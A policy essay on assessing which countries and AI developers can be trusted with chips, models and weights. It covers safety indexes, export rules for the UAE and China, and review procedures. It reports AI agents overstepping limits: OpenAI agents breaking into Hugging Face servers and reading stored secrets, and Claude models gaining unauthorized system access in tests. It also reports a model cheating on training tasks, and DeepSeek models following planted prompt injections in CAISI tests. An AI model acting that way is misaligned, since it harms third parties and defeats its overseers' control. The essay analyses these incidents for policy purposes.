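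The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also got into accounts at two other services and read 956 stored secrets, such as login credentials, on OpenAI's own systems. This is unusually direct evidence about OpenAI's internal security, which neither the SaferAI study nor the index could examine, though it doesn't prove that a thief could have taken the company's weights.

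OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders investigate. It gave METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI, about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, and they published a 91-page analysis. But OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the decision of 27 June, so the public has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled the warnings. Forlini adds that the company did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

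### Anthropic's incidents and the pauses

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests dating back to April. Days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The known damage was smaller than at Hugging Face, but Anthropic may have taken longer than OpenAI to notice. In a later assessment, Anthropic conceded that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehavior this severe.

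Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). It also delayed its next model, Astra, and kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security rules. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and suspended the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. Most training had resumed by 31 August.

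A pause after a public embarrassment is weak evidence of caution, because the company has few attractive alternatives. Anthropic's decisions from before July are more informative. In February it discarded three days of training on one model after the model began cheating on its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. These measures took time and money, and nobody outside the company was demanding them. But only Anthropic has described them, and it admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks. It plans an independent review of the incidents by METR.

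### The pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed it to pause training of more capable models if its safeguards were not good enough, even if no competitor paused. The one exception was that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor developed dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 of the framework removed the commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Anthropic now says it would consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors.

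The serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones take the lead. But this argument applies to every company, and if each one may relax its standards because another has, the least careful company ends up setting the standard for all. The old pledge was also easier to check, since an outsider could compare Anthropic's safeguards with its own policy unless the company invoked the exception. Under the new wording, whether Anthropic pauses depends partly on its own judgment about competitors.

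OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges too. One of the experts behind the index wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

Anthropic explained itself at length, but when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2025, Stelling and colleagues found weaker commitments without a clear justification. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind's new version allowed it to defend a release by arguing that the added risk was small compared with competitors' models.

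The August pauses show that a company can stop some work without a pledge. But they lasted a few weeks and covered only particular tests and training tasks. Anthropic never had to decide whether to stop building stronger models while its competitors continued, which was the choice the old pledge was written for.

### Chinese developers

None of the three Chinese companies in the index has published a safety framework. Z.ai pledged in Seoul to publish one, under its earlier name, Zhipu, but Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the pledge. Five other signatories also had not kept it when SaferAI did its study: MiniMax and 01.AI in China, Inflection AI in the United States, Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates.

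In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary pledges through a Chinese industry alliance to test their models for dangers and set up safety teams. Chinese companies also work under binding rules on content, labeling and security assessments, with fines of up to 5 percent of turnover, so they have less reason than American companies to publish policies of their own. The Future of Life Institute gave its experts a summary of these rules to make the comparison fairer, but it notes that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

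Direct tests avoid this problem because they measure the model. In September 2025 CAISI, the American government's testing center, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. Anthropic's figures on how often DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with malicious requests come from this evaluation. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in material the models had to read during a task. The best-protected DeepSeek model was about 12 times as likely as the American models to follow those instructions.

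CAISI chose the comparisons, and it is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI abroad. It measured, among other things, how often a model repeated the Chinese Communist Party's claims, which is a fair concern for buyers but separate from whether the model is safe. Still, DeepSeek's weights are public, so anyone who doubts the results can repeat the tests. CAISI later worked with Britain to measure how well Kimi K3 can hack, but this reveals little about how carefully Moonshot AI prepared the model's release.

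CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own servers, without any filters DeepSeek adds to its hosted service. In its own tests, published in *Nature* the same month, DeepSeek rated R1 alone about as safe as OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and considerably safer with the company's filters. A hospital that downloads the weights gets the less protected version unless it adds filters itself.

A developer that releases open weights can't recall them, so it has to take nearly all of its precautions before release. OpenAI did this reasonably well for its own open-weight models in August 2025. It first trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a hostile user could make of it. An assessor can ask DeepSeek, Mistral or Meta for an equivalent test. But open weights also let outsiders inspect a model without the company's permission, and no government can cut off their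 access the way Washington briefly cut off the British institute's.

### Which gaps are real?

Poor scores can reflect what a company does, what it discloses or what an evaluator chose to count.

| Finding | Best explanation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral and Z.ai have no published framework | Conduct | Both promised to publish one |
| DeepSeek has no published framework | Unclear | It never promised one, and it may have an internal policy |
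| DeepSeek's models obey malicious requests | Conduct | Testers measured it, though without the service's filters |
| Alibaba and DeepSeek got a D and a D− for sharing information | Disclosure, and partly the evaluator's choices | Neither answered the institute's survey, which itself counts |
| Few known incidents at Chinese developers | Disclosure | Anthropic found its own incidents only when it looked |
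| G42 came third in the SaferAI study | Possible evaluator bias | SaferAI helped to write the framework |

DeepSeek's test results matter more than its missing framework. The CAISI tests show at least one real weakness that more documentation would not fix. An assessor who had only the index might miss this and attribute DeepSeek's F to secrecy.

### Are developers in democracies more responsible?

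The five American-owned companies in the index average 1.78 points, and the three Chinese ones average 0.74. But the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, a spread about twice the gap between the two averages. Mistral came last, although France has strong courts and the company is subject to the EU's AI law.

Pairing each of the six companies from democracies with each of the three from China gives 18 pairs. The company from a democracy has the higher score in 13 of them. An assessor who judged only by nationality would pick the lower-scoring company in the other five, each time xAI or Mistral. In the domain on current harms, Alibaba and Z.ai each got a C−, while Meta got a D− and xAI and Mistral each got an F.

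Even the 13 pairs don't show that democracy makes companies careful. The three highest scorers are also rich companies with large safety teams and leading models, and Chinese developers might do better with the same resources. Democracy also affects the evidence, because reporters, lawsuits and whistleblowers push companies to publish more, which raises their grades for openness, and uncover harms that lower other grades.

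Democracies offer better ways to find out what a company did. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, which could produce documents that METR and Redwood never saw. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own published framework. These powers make it easier to catch a careless company, but an assessor still has to examine the evidence they produce.

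A developer's nationality also changes too slowly to reflect changes in its conduct. In the half year before the summer index, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and Anthropic gave up its pledge, while both remained American. A company's home country affects who can give it orders, but an assessor should judge that separately.

An assessor could start a direct inspection by requesting a few things that any developer can provide, in confidence if necessary: the full test report on the latest model, a list of the accounts with access to its weights, and the three dates for the developer's last serious incident. The assessor could then have an independent team try to gain access to the weights. The most revealing document might be the record of a release that the safety staff opposed. If the company has no such record, the assessor should ask the safety staff whether they have ever opposed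 a release.

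## Combining the findings into a decision with conditions

Somebody has to turn the findings from the five tests into a yes, a no or a limited yes. The obvious method is to score each test and average the scores. Suppose a supplier scores two countries from 0 to 10. The first gets 9 on four tests and 1 on oversight, because nobody there can stop the government. The second gets 7 on all five.

### An average, a minimum or a series of steps

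The first country averages 7.4 and the second 7, so a supplier that uses averages would prefer the first. An average assumes that strength on one test makes up for weakness on another. Sometimes it does, but if the supplier gives the first country a copy of its best model, the four 9s won't stop a new interior minister from using it against the opposition. Excellent computer security, for example, doesn't prevent a government from misusing its own copy.

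Multiplying the scores, as V-Dem does in half of its basic index, penalizes a failure more heavily. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the five scores multiplied together) is 5.8 for the first country and 7 for the second. But high scores can still make up for a failure. Four 10s and a 2, for example, have a geometric mean of 7.2.

Setting a minimum score for every test prevents high scores on some tests from making up for a low score on another. With a minimum of 5, the first country fails regardless of its other scores. But errors accumulate across tests. If each test wrongly fails a qualified applicant 10 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, five tests wrongly reject 41 percent of qualified applicants (1 − 0.9^5). Having a fresh team repeat any failed test would cut this to about 5 percent, but it would also give unqualified applicants a second chance to pass. If one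 test has a 10 percent chance of missing a real failure, two attempts raise that chance to 19 percent.

The third method sets a different minimum for each level of access and lets the recipient move up. A supplier might require at least 3 on every test for monitored hosted access, 5 for chips and 8 for weights. The country with five 7s would get chips but no weights. The country with the 1 would get nothing yet, but it could accept a condition that makes up for its weak oversight. For example, a provider abroad could monitor a hospital's use of a model and switch it off to stop misuse. The supplier could then raise the oversight score to 3 for that hospital alone.

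Averaging scores is fine for ranking applicants that have already met every minimum, such as a dozen hospitals competing for six early places on a hosted model. Strict minimums suit sharing model weights and joint development, which a supplier cannot take back. Granting access in steps works best for supplying chips and for other long relationships, where the supplier can use the recipient's conduct at one stage to decide on the next.

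### What conditions can verify today

A condition can replace trust only to the extent that somebody can check it.

| Condition | What it can verify today | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting abroad | What the customer asks the model, if the provider keeps logs | What the customer does with the answers |
| Chip location checks | Roughly where an enrolled, working chip is | Who is using the chip, and for what |
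| Inspection | The number of chips, the guards and the customer records on the day | Use between visits, or customers missing from the records |
| Government assurances | The promise, its legal form and past compliance | What the next government will do |
| Staged delivery | Conduct before each new delivery | Conduct after the last one |
| Outside evaluators | What a model can do in a test, and whether a hired team can steal it | That the model has no hidden behavior |
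| Cut-off clauses | That hosted access stops, if the provider has rehearsed it | That delivered chips stop working or copied weights disappear |

Location checks rely on the speed of light, which in optical fiber is about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a coded question and receives the signed answer 10 milliseconds later, the chip can be at most about 1,000 kilometers away. That rules out Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometers away. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional software that could report a chip's location. But a chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

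Belfield also describes a way to check how chips are used. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that responds late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work, which protects the customer's secrets but also means the auditor can't tell a weather forecast from a surveillance program. Belfield would combine these checks with a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number, and with random audits of who holds each chip. These are only proposals, so a supplier can't yet rely on them.

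Staged delivery is weakest at the end, because a buyer has the least reason to comply with the conditions once the last chip arrives. But chips become outdated quickly, so a buyer that wants the next generation still has a reason to comply.

### Three cases

For each case, the assessor asks what the recipient would get, whether the supplier could take it back, which tests the recipient fails, and whether a verifiable condition would address each failure. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence for each test.

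| Test | United Arab Emirates | China | United States, judged by an ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | High at home, moderate abroad | High at home and abroad | Moderate: spying on foreigners, and cut-offs |
| Oversight | Poor | Poor | Good courts, weaker Congress, few rights for foreigners |
| Institutional stability | Stable regime, policy made by a few people | Stable regime, unclear succession | Falling ratings, abrupt policy changes |
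| Government pressure | The state controls the main developers | Very strong | Strong, but a rich developer can sue |
| Developer conduct | Mixed evidence | Weak on the published evidence | The best scores, and serious incidents |

### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates have received chips under three successive arrangements, the first of which was between companies. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the two companies signed a binding assurance agreement that their governments had helped to shape. Microsoft told Reuters that it could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. Microsoft was also considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center for chips and model weights. Arbitration can make a company pay, but it can't recover a stolen model or prevent police from entering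 the data center.

The governments made the second arrangement themselves. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a technology framework between the two countries and a 1-gigawatt data center, the start of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary plan for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Approvals came more slowly. Microsoft said it received licenses in September 2025 for chips equivalent to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s, and in November Commerce approved up to 35,000 top chips for G42.

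A rule of 14 July 2026 then removed the license requirement for approved recipients. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A*, these include eight American companies and all Emirati government agencies, among them the armed forces, but not state-owned companies. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved for 270 days, or until about 10 April 2027 if the period began on publication. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for an individual review of their compliance record.

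It is hard to tell how much equipment is running. Stargate UAE, the campus's first phase, was due to open its first 200 megawatts this year, but in late October The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) found its progress unclear. An executive at a state-owned AI company was more positive in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, which reported that the 200 megawatts were almost finished. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reports another large deployment, but the expansion includes a data center in the United States, so some of those chips may be outside Abu Dhabi.

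None of the five tests covers the risk of another country bombing the data center. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. The National also reports that the Emirates are reworking the campus into a network of smaller sites, some of them underground. That should make the chips harder to destroy, but inspectors will have more sites to visit.

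The Emirates fail on oversight, and their developers can't refuse the state. Hosted access can compensate for those failures with ordinary customers, because the provider can monitor use and stop it. It would be reasonable to deliver chips in stages to data centers whose operators control the customer list and let an outside auditor inspect it. The security agencies would get neither chips nor restricted models, and nobody would get the newest weights.

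The July rule does nearly the reverse by approving every government agency in advance, even though government agencies are the ones that carry out repression. Advance approval makes some sense if the only fear is that chips will leak to China, since the Emirati army is unlikely to resell them. The 270-day limit on G42 is a better idea, although becoming an American company would not move its data centers out of Abu Dhabi.

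The best argument for more generous treatment is that American influence has worked. G42 gave up its Chinese equipment and investments to get American technology, and a refusal now might send it back to Chinese suppliers, who would attach no conditions about repression. The Emirates also don't need a gigawatt of chips to monitor dissidents, since they were doing so years ago. This is a good reason to keep selling, but it doesn't justify approving the security agencies in advance. The size of the campus also matters, because in 2024 Belfield expected a frontier training run in 2030 to need about 5 gigawatts, so the full campus could train a leading model.

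### China

China can buy some H200-class chips under case-by-case licenses but gets no restricted American models. It fails the same tests as the Emirates, there is more evidence of its coercion abroad, and no condition on Chinese territory is strong enough to make up for those failures. An American laboratory can test the chips before they leave, but no independent inspector can check who uses them in Shanghai. Hosted access is easier to monitor, but a hacking unit could learn something from a restricted model before the provider notices, so withholding these models is the right decision.

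The chip sales are harder to justify. On 20 November Trump defended them by arguing that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). But he wanted China to get only older chips and said he would accept selling none. He also claimed that day that the United States was ten years ahead in chipmaking (Rainey, *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies*, 2026). If that were true, China could not soon make equivalent chips, and refusing to sell would delay it for a long time.

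A better argument for selling chips to China is that a small enough quantity could make little difference while keeping some Chinese engineers on American software. The supplier would then need a firm limit on the total, since it can't verify how the chips are used. It would also have to accept that buyers might put the chips to the worst possible use, or use them for other work and so free other chips for that use.

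Safety talks require much less trust, because a country can warn another about a dangerous incident without giving it a model. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The negotiators kept chip controls out of the talks. Days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But in mid-November the alert system still wasn't operating, and VOA reported that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

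Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" without giving details. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) notes that the Chinese account did not mention chips.

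TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military promise or which actions count as major. "Involved" could also mean very little, since it would describe the Israeli analysts who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets.

The alert system is more promising because the two governments can rehearse it. They can check that someone answers at night and understands the message, but not that the other side reports everything or knows what there is to report. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, the US government could not have identified whose agents they were until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked, because OpenAI itself didn't know before then. A government that wants a fast channel to Beijing first needs rules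 that make its own developers look for incidents and report them quickly.

### The United States, as judged by an ally

A European ally whose tax office, hospitals and power companies use American models has to decide how much disruption it could tolerate if access stopped. It has good reasons to keep using them, since American developers have the best models and the highest safety scores. But its citizens can't vote in American elections and have few rights in American courts, and the June order against Anthropic affected allies and adversaries alike.

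Local hosting would help less than it seems. On 20 November Trump said that American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centers in other countries (Associated Press, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, 2026). He had not discussed the idea with his staff, according to Rainey, so it may never become policy. The tax would also conflict with his July rule, which made it easier for eight American companies to bring chips to the Emirates. Even a finished data center in the ally's capital would belong to a company that has to obey American export law.

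The ally can work out what a fallback is worth. Suppose that losing American models would cost its public services 5 million euros a day, and that it puts the chance of a 19-day cut-off, as long as the strictest phase of the June order, at 10 percent a year. The expected loss is:

0.10 × 19 days × €5 million = €9.5 million a year

A fallback that could do 60 percent of the work would save about 5.7 million euros a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that. The estimate is probably too low for a political dispute, because a cut-off might last until the ally gives in.

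The ally should keep using American models for most work, but have an open-weight model ready on its own machines and a second supplier under another government. Hospitals and power companies should rehearse switching to these backups once a year. The ally should not let any service depend on an American model if people would die when access to it was interrupted.

A fallback model is most useful against accidental disruption by American policy, which is much more likely than a deliberate break. The June order disrupted allies even though it wasn't meant to hurt them. The best argument against spending a few million euros on a fallback is that it would add little independence, because the ally already depends on the United States for its defense. If Washington wanted to hurt the ally, it could withdraw troops or stop supplying parts for fighter jets. The best open-weight fallback may also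 be Chinese.

### Sharing control instead

Countries that distrust both leading suppliers could build frontier AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "AI bridge powers", mid-sized economies that have considerable talent and computing power but can't reach the frontier alone. Its 29 contributors include Yoshua Bengio, who also led the international safety report, and several researchers at Oxford.

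They describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A country that adopts American or Chinese models risks cut-offs, data theft and worse terms of trade, while one that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. The blueprint compares four ways out:

- Importing closed models is cheap at first but leaves the supplier in control.
- Open models reduce the dependence, but they lag behind and might disappear if governments stop their release.
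- A national champion is expensive and duplicates what the neighbors are building.
- A partnership shares the fixed cost of training, which is the same however many countries use the model.

The blueprint rates the partnership best in every column of its comparison, as expected of a document written to propose it. It is also inconsistent about the main alternative. One passage gives the lag of open models as three months for certain abilities, and another gives it as more than six months.

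The project would be hard. According to the blueprint, the United States had computing power equal to about 1.08 million H100 chips in October 2025, nearly 14 times as much as the other G7 countries together. The blueprint projects that a leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, so the EU's commitments of more than 20 billion euros would buy about one. Abecassis and colleagues concede that the partners would probably need to invest significantly more to keep up.

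The argument about talent is more convincing, although it relies on a generous count. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but some of them left for California long ago and may not want to return.

Belfield would put the United States in charge of a partnership. The US government, its allies and the companies would first agree on a pilot project. If the pilot worked, the partnership would expand, then absorb the remaining frontier projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. It would have far more computing power than the bridge powers, but it would do little for an ally whose main worry is the US government.

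The two plans would choose their members differently. The bridge powers would select each other for what they can contribute and for a shared interest in protecting their sovereignty and democratic values. That leaves out the United States and China and clearly includes France and Britain. India has the talent, but whether it fits would depend on whose view of its democracy the members accept. The Emirates have money and electricity, but under the blueprint members would try to avoid computing power owned by foreign companies, and much of what the Emirates are building is foreign-owned. Membership in Belfield's project starts from alliance with the United States. However, his separate rule for chip imports would let any country buy chips if it passes an international inspection of its AI regulation, regardless of its alliances.

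Either partnership would need a way to remove a member. CERN, the European physics laboratory that the blueprint cites as a precedent, suspended Russia's observer status within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine but didn't end its cooperation agreement with Russia until November 2024. An expelled partner in an AI project could take the model weights with it. The members should therefore keep the weights at jointly guarded sites, give one another hosted access, and be able to end any member's access by a vote of the others.

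### Signs of a bad assessment

**Officials with a financial link to an applicant should leave the decision to others.** Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, and others agreed to invest $500 million in the Trump family's new cryptocurrency company. They received 49 percent of it, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips*. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and the Emirates' part in the war is a plausible reason for the July rule. But outsiders can't tell how much the war and the investment each counted, and this alone damages the assessment. Outside evaluators should at least disclose their ties to an applicant, as SaferAI did when it said it had helped to write G42's framework.

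**The criteria change after the result.** Earlier administrations had refused the Emirates because they feared chips would leak to China. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that when Commerce relaxed the rules, it cited support for the war against Iran and the Emirates' position as America's largest trading partner in the Middle East. It also praised Emirati efforts against diversion, which are relevant to the original concern. Such a change can be detected by checking when each criterion first appeared. If nobody mentioned a criterion until the applicant could meet it, it probably didn't determine the outcome.

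**The criteria are secret.** If a rejected applicant can't name one thing it could change, the assessor has kept too much secret. The early-access framework under Executive Order 14409 has this problem.

A test of trust is flawed if nobody could fail it, or if nobody who failed could requalify. An assessor should be able to describe an ally that would fail and a rival that would pass. If every ally passes automatically, the assessor is only checking alliances. A list from which no country has ever been removed may be just as uninformative, unless it is very new. A standard that everyone violates, such as the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate", is also flawed, because it lets officials choose whom to punish.

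### Review, appeal and withdrawal

Every approval should have an expiry date, so that it ends unless officials renew it. G42's approval has one, but Mondaq mentions none for the Emirati armed forces. The supplier should also publish a list of events that would trigger an earlier review, such as the discovery of an undisclosed customer or a minister's refusal to obey a court.

As a hypothetical example, a supplier has approved 20,000 chips for a data center, to be sent in four yearly deliveries. After the second delivery, an auditor discovers that the operator rented 1,500 chips to a company missing from its customer list.

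1. *Suspension.* The supplier stops the third delivery at once, but lets the hospital that uses the same data center continue. If the missing company was using a hosted model, the provider closes that account the same day.
2. *Reasons.* Within seven days, the operator receives a written explanation. The government may keep an informant's name secret, but it must disclose enough for the operator to answer.
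3. *Response.* The operator has 30 days to produce its records. It might show that the company was a legitimate customer whom a clerk had entered under an old name.
4. *Decision.* Officials who did not order the suspension decide whether to lift it, add conditions or end the approval. If they miss a 60-day deadline, the suspension lapses.
5. *Appeal.* A body outside the ministry can see the secret evidence and reverse the decision. The suspension stays in force during the appeal, because chips delivered by mistake are hard to recover.
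6. *Requalification.* A final refusal states what the operator would have to change and when it may apply again, for example after a year of clean audits.

The time limits are illustrative, and a dangerous model might need shorter ones. They are meant to keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent simply because nobody reviewed it.

American law does not currently provide all of this, because courts have little power to review export licensing. A supplier can write some of the rules into its contracts, including notice and a period for moving data, but a government order would override them.

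People other than the applicants should also be able to appeal. An exile whom a recipient's police are tracking may know more about misuse than the auditor does, but has no contract under which to complain. The review body should accept evidence from people like her, protect their names and be able to reopen an approval because of what they report. If the approval is for model weights, the body has to hear from them before the transfer, because a successful appeal afterward couldn't get the weights back.
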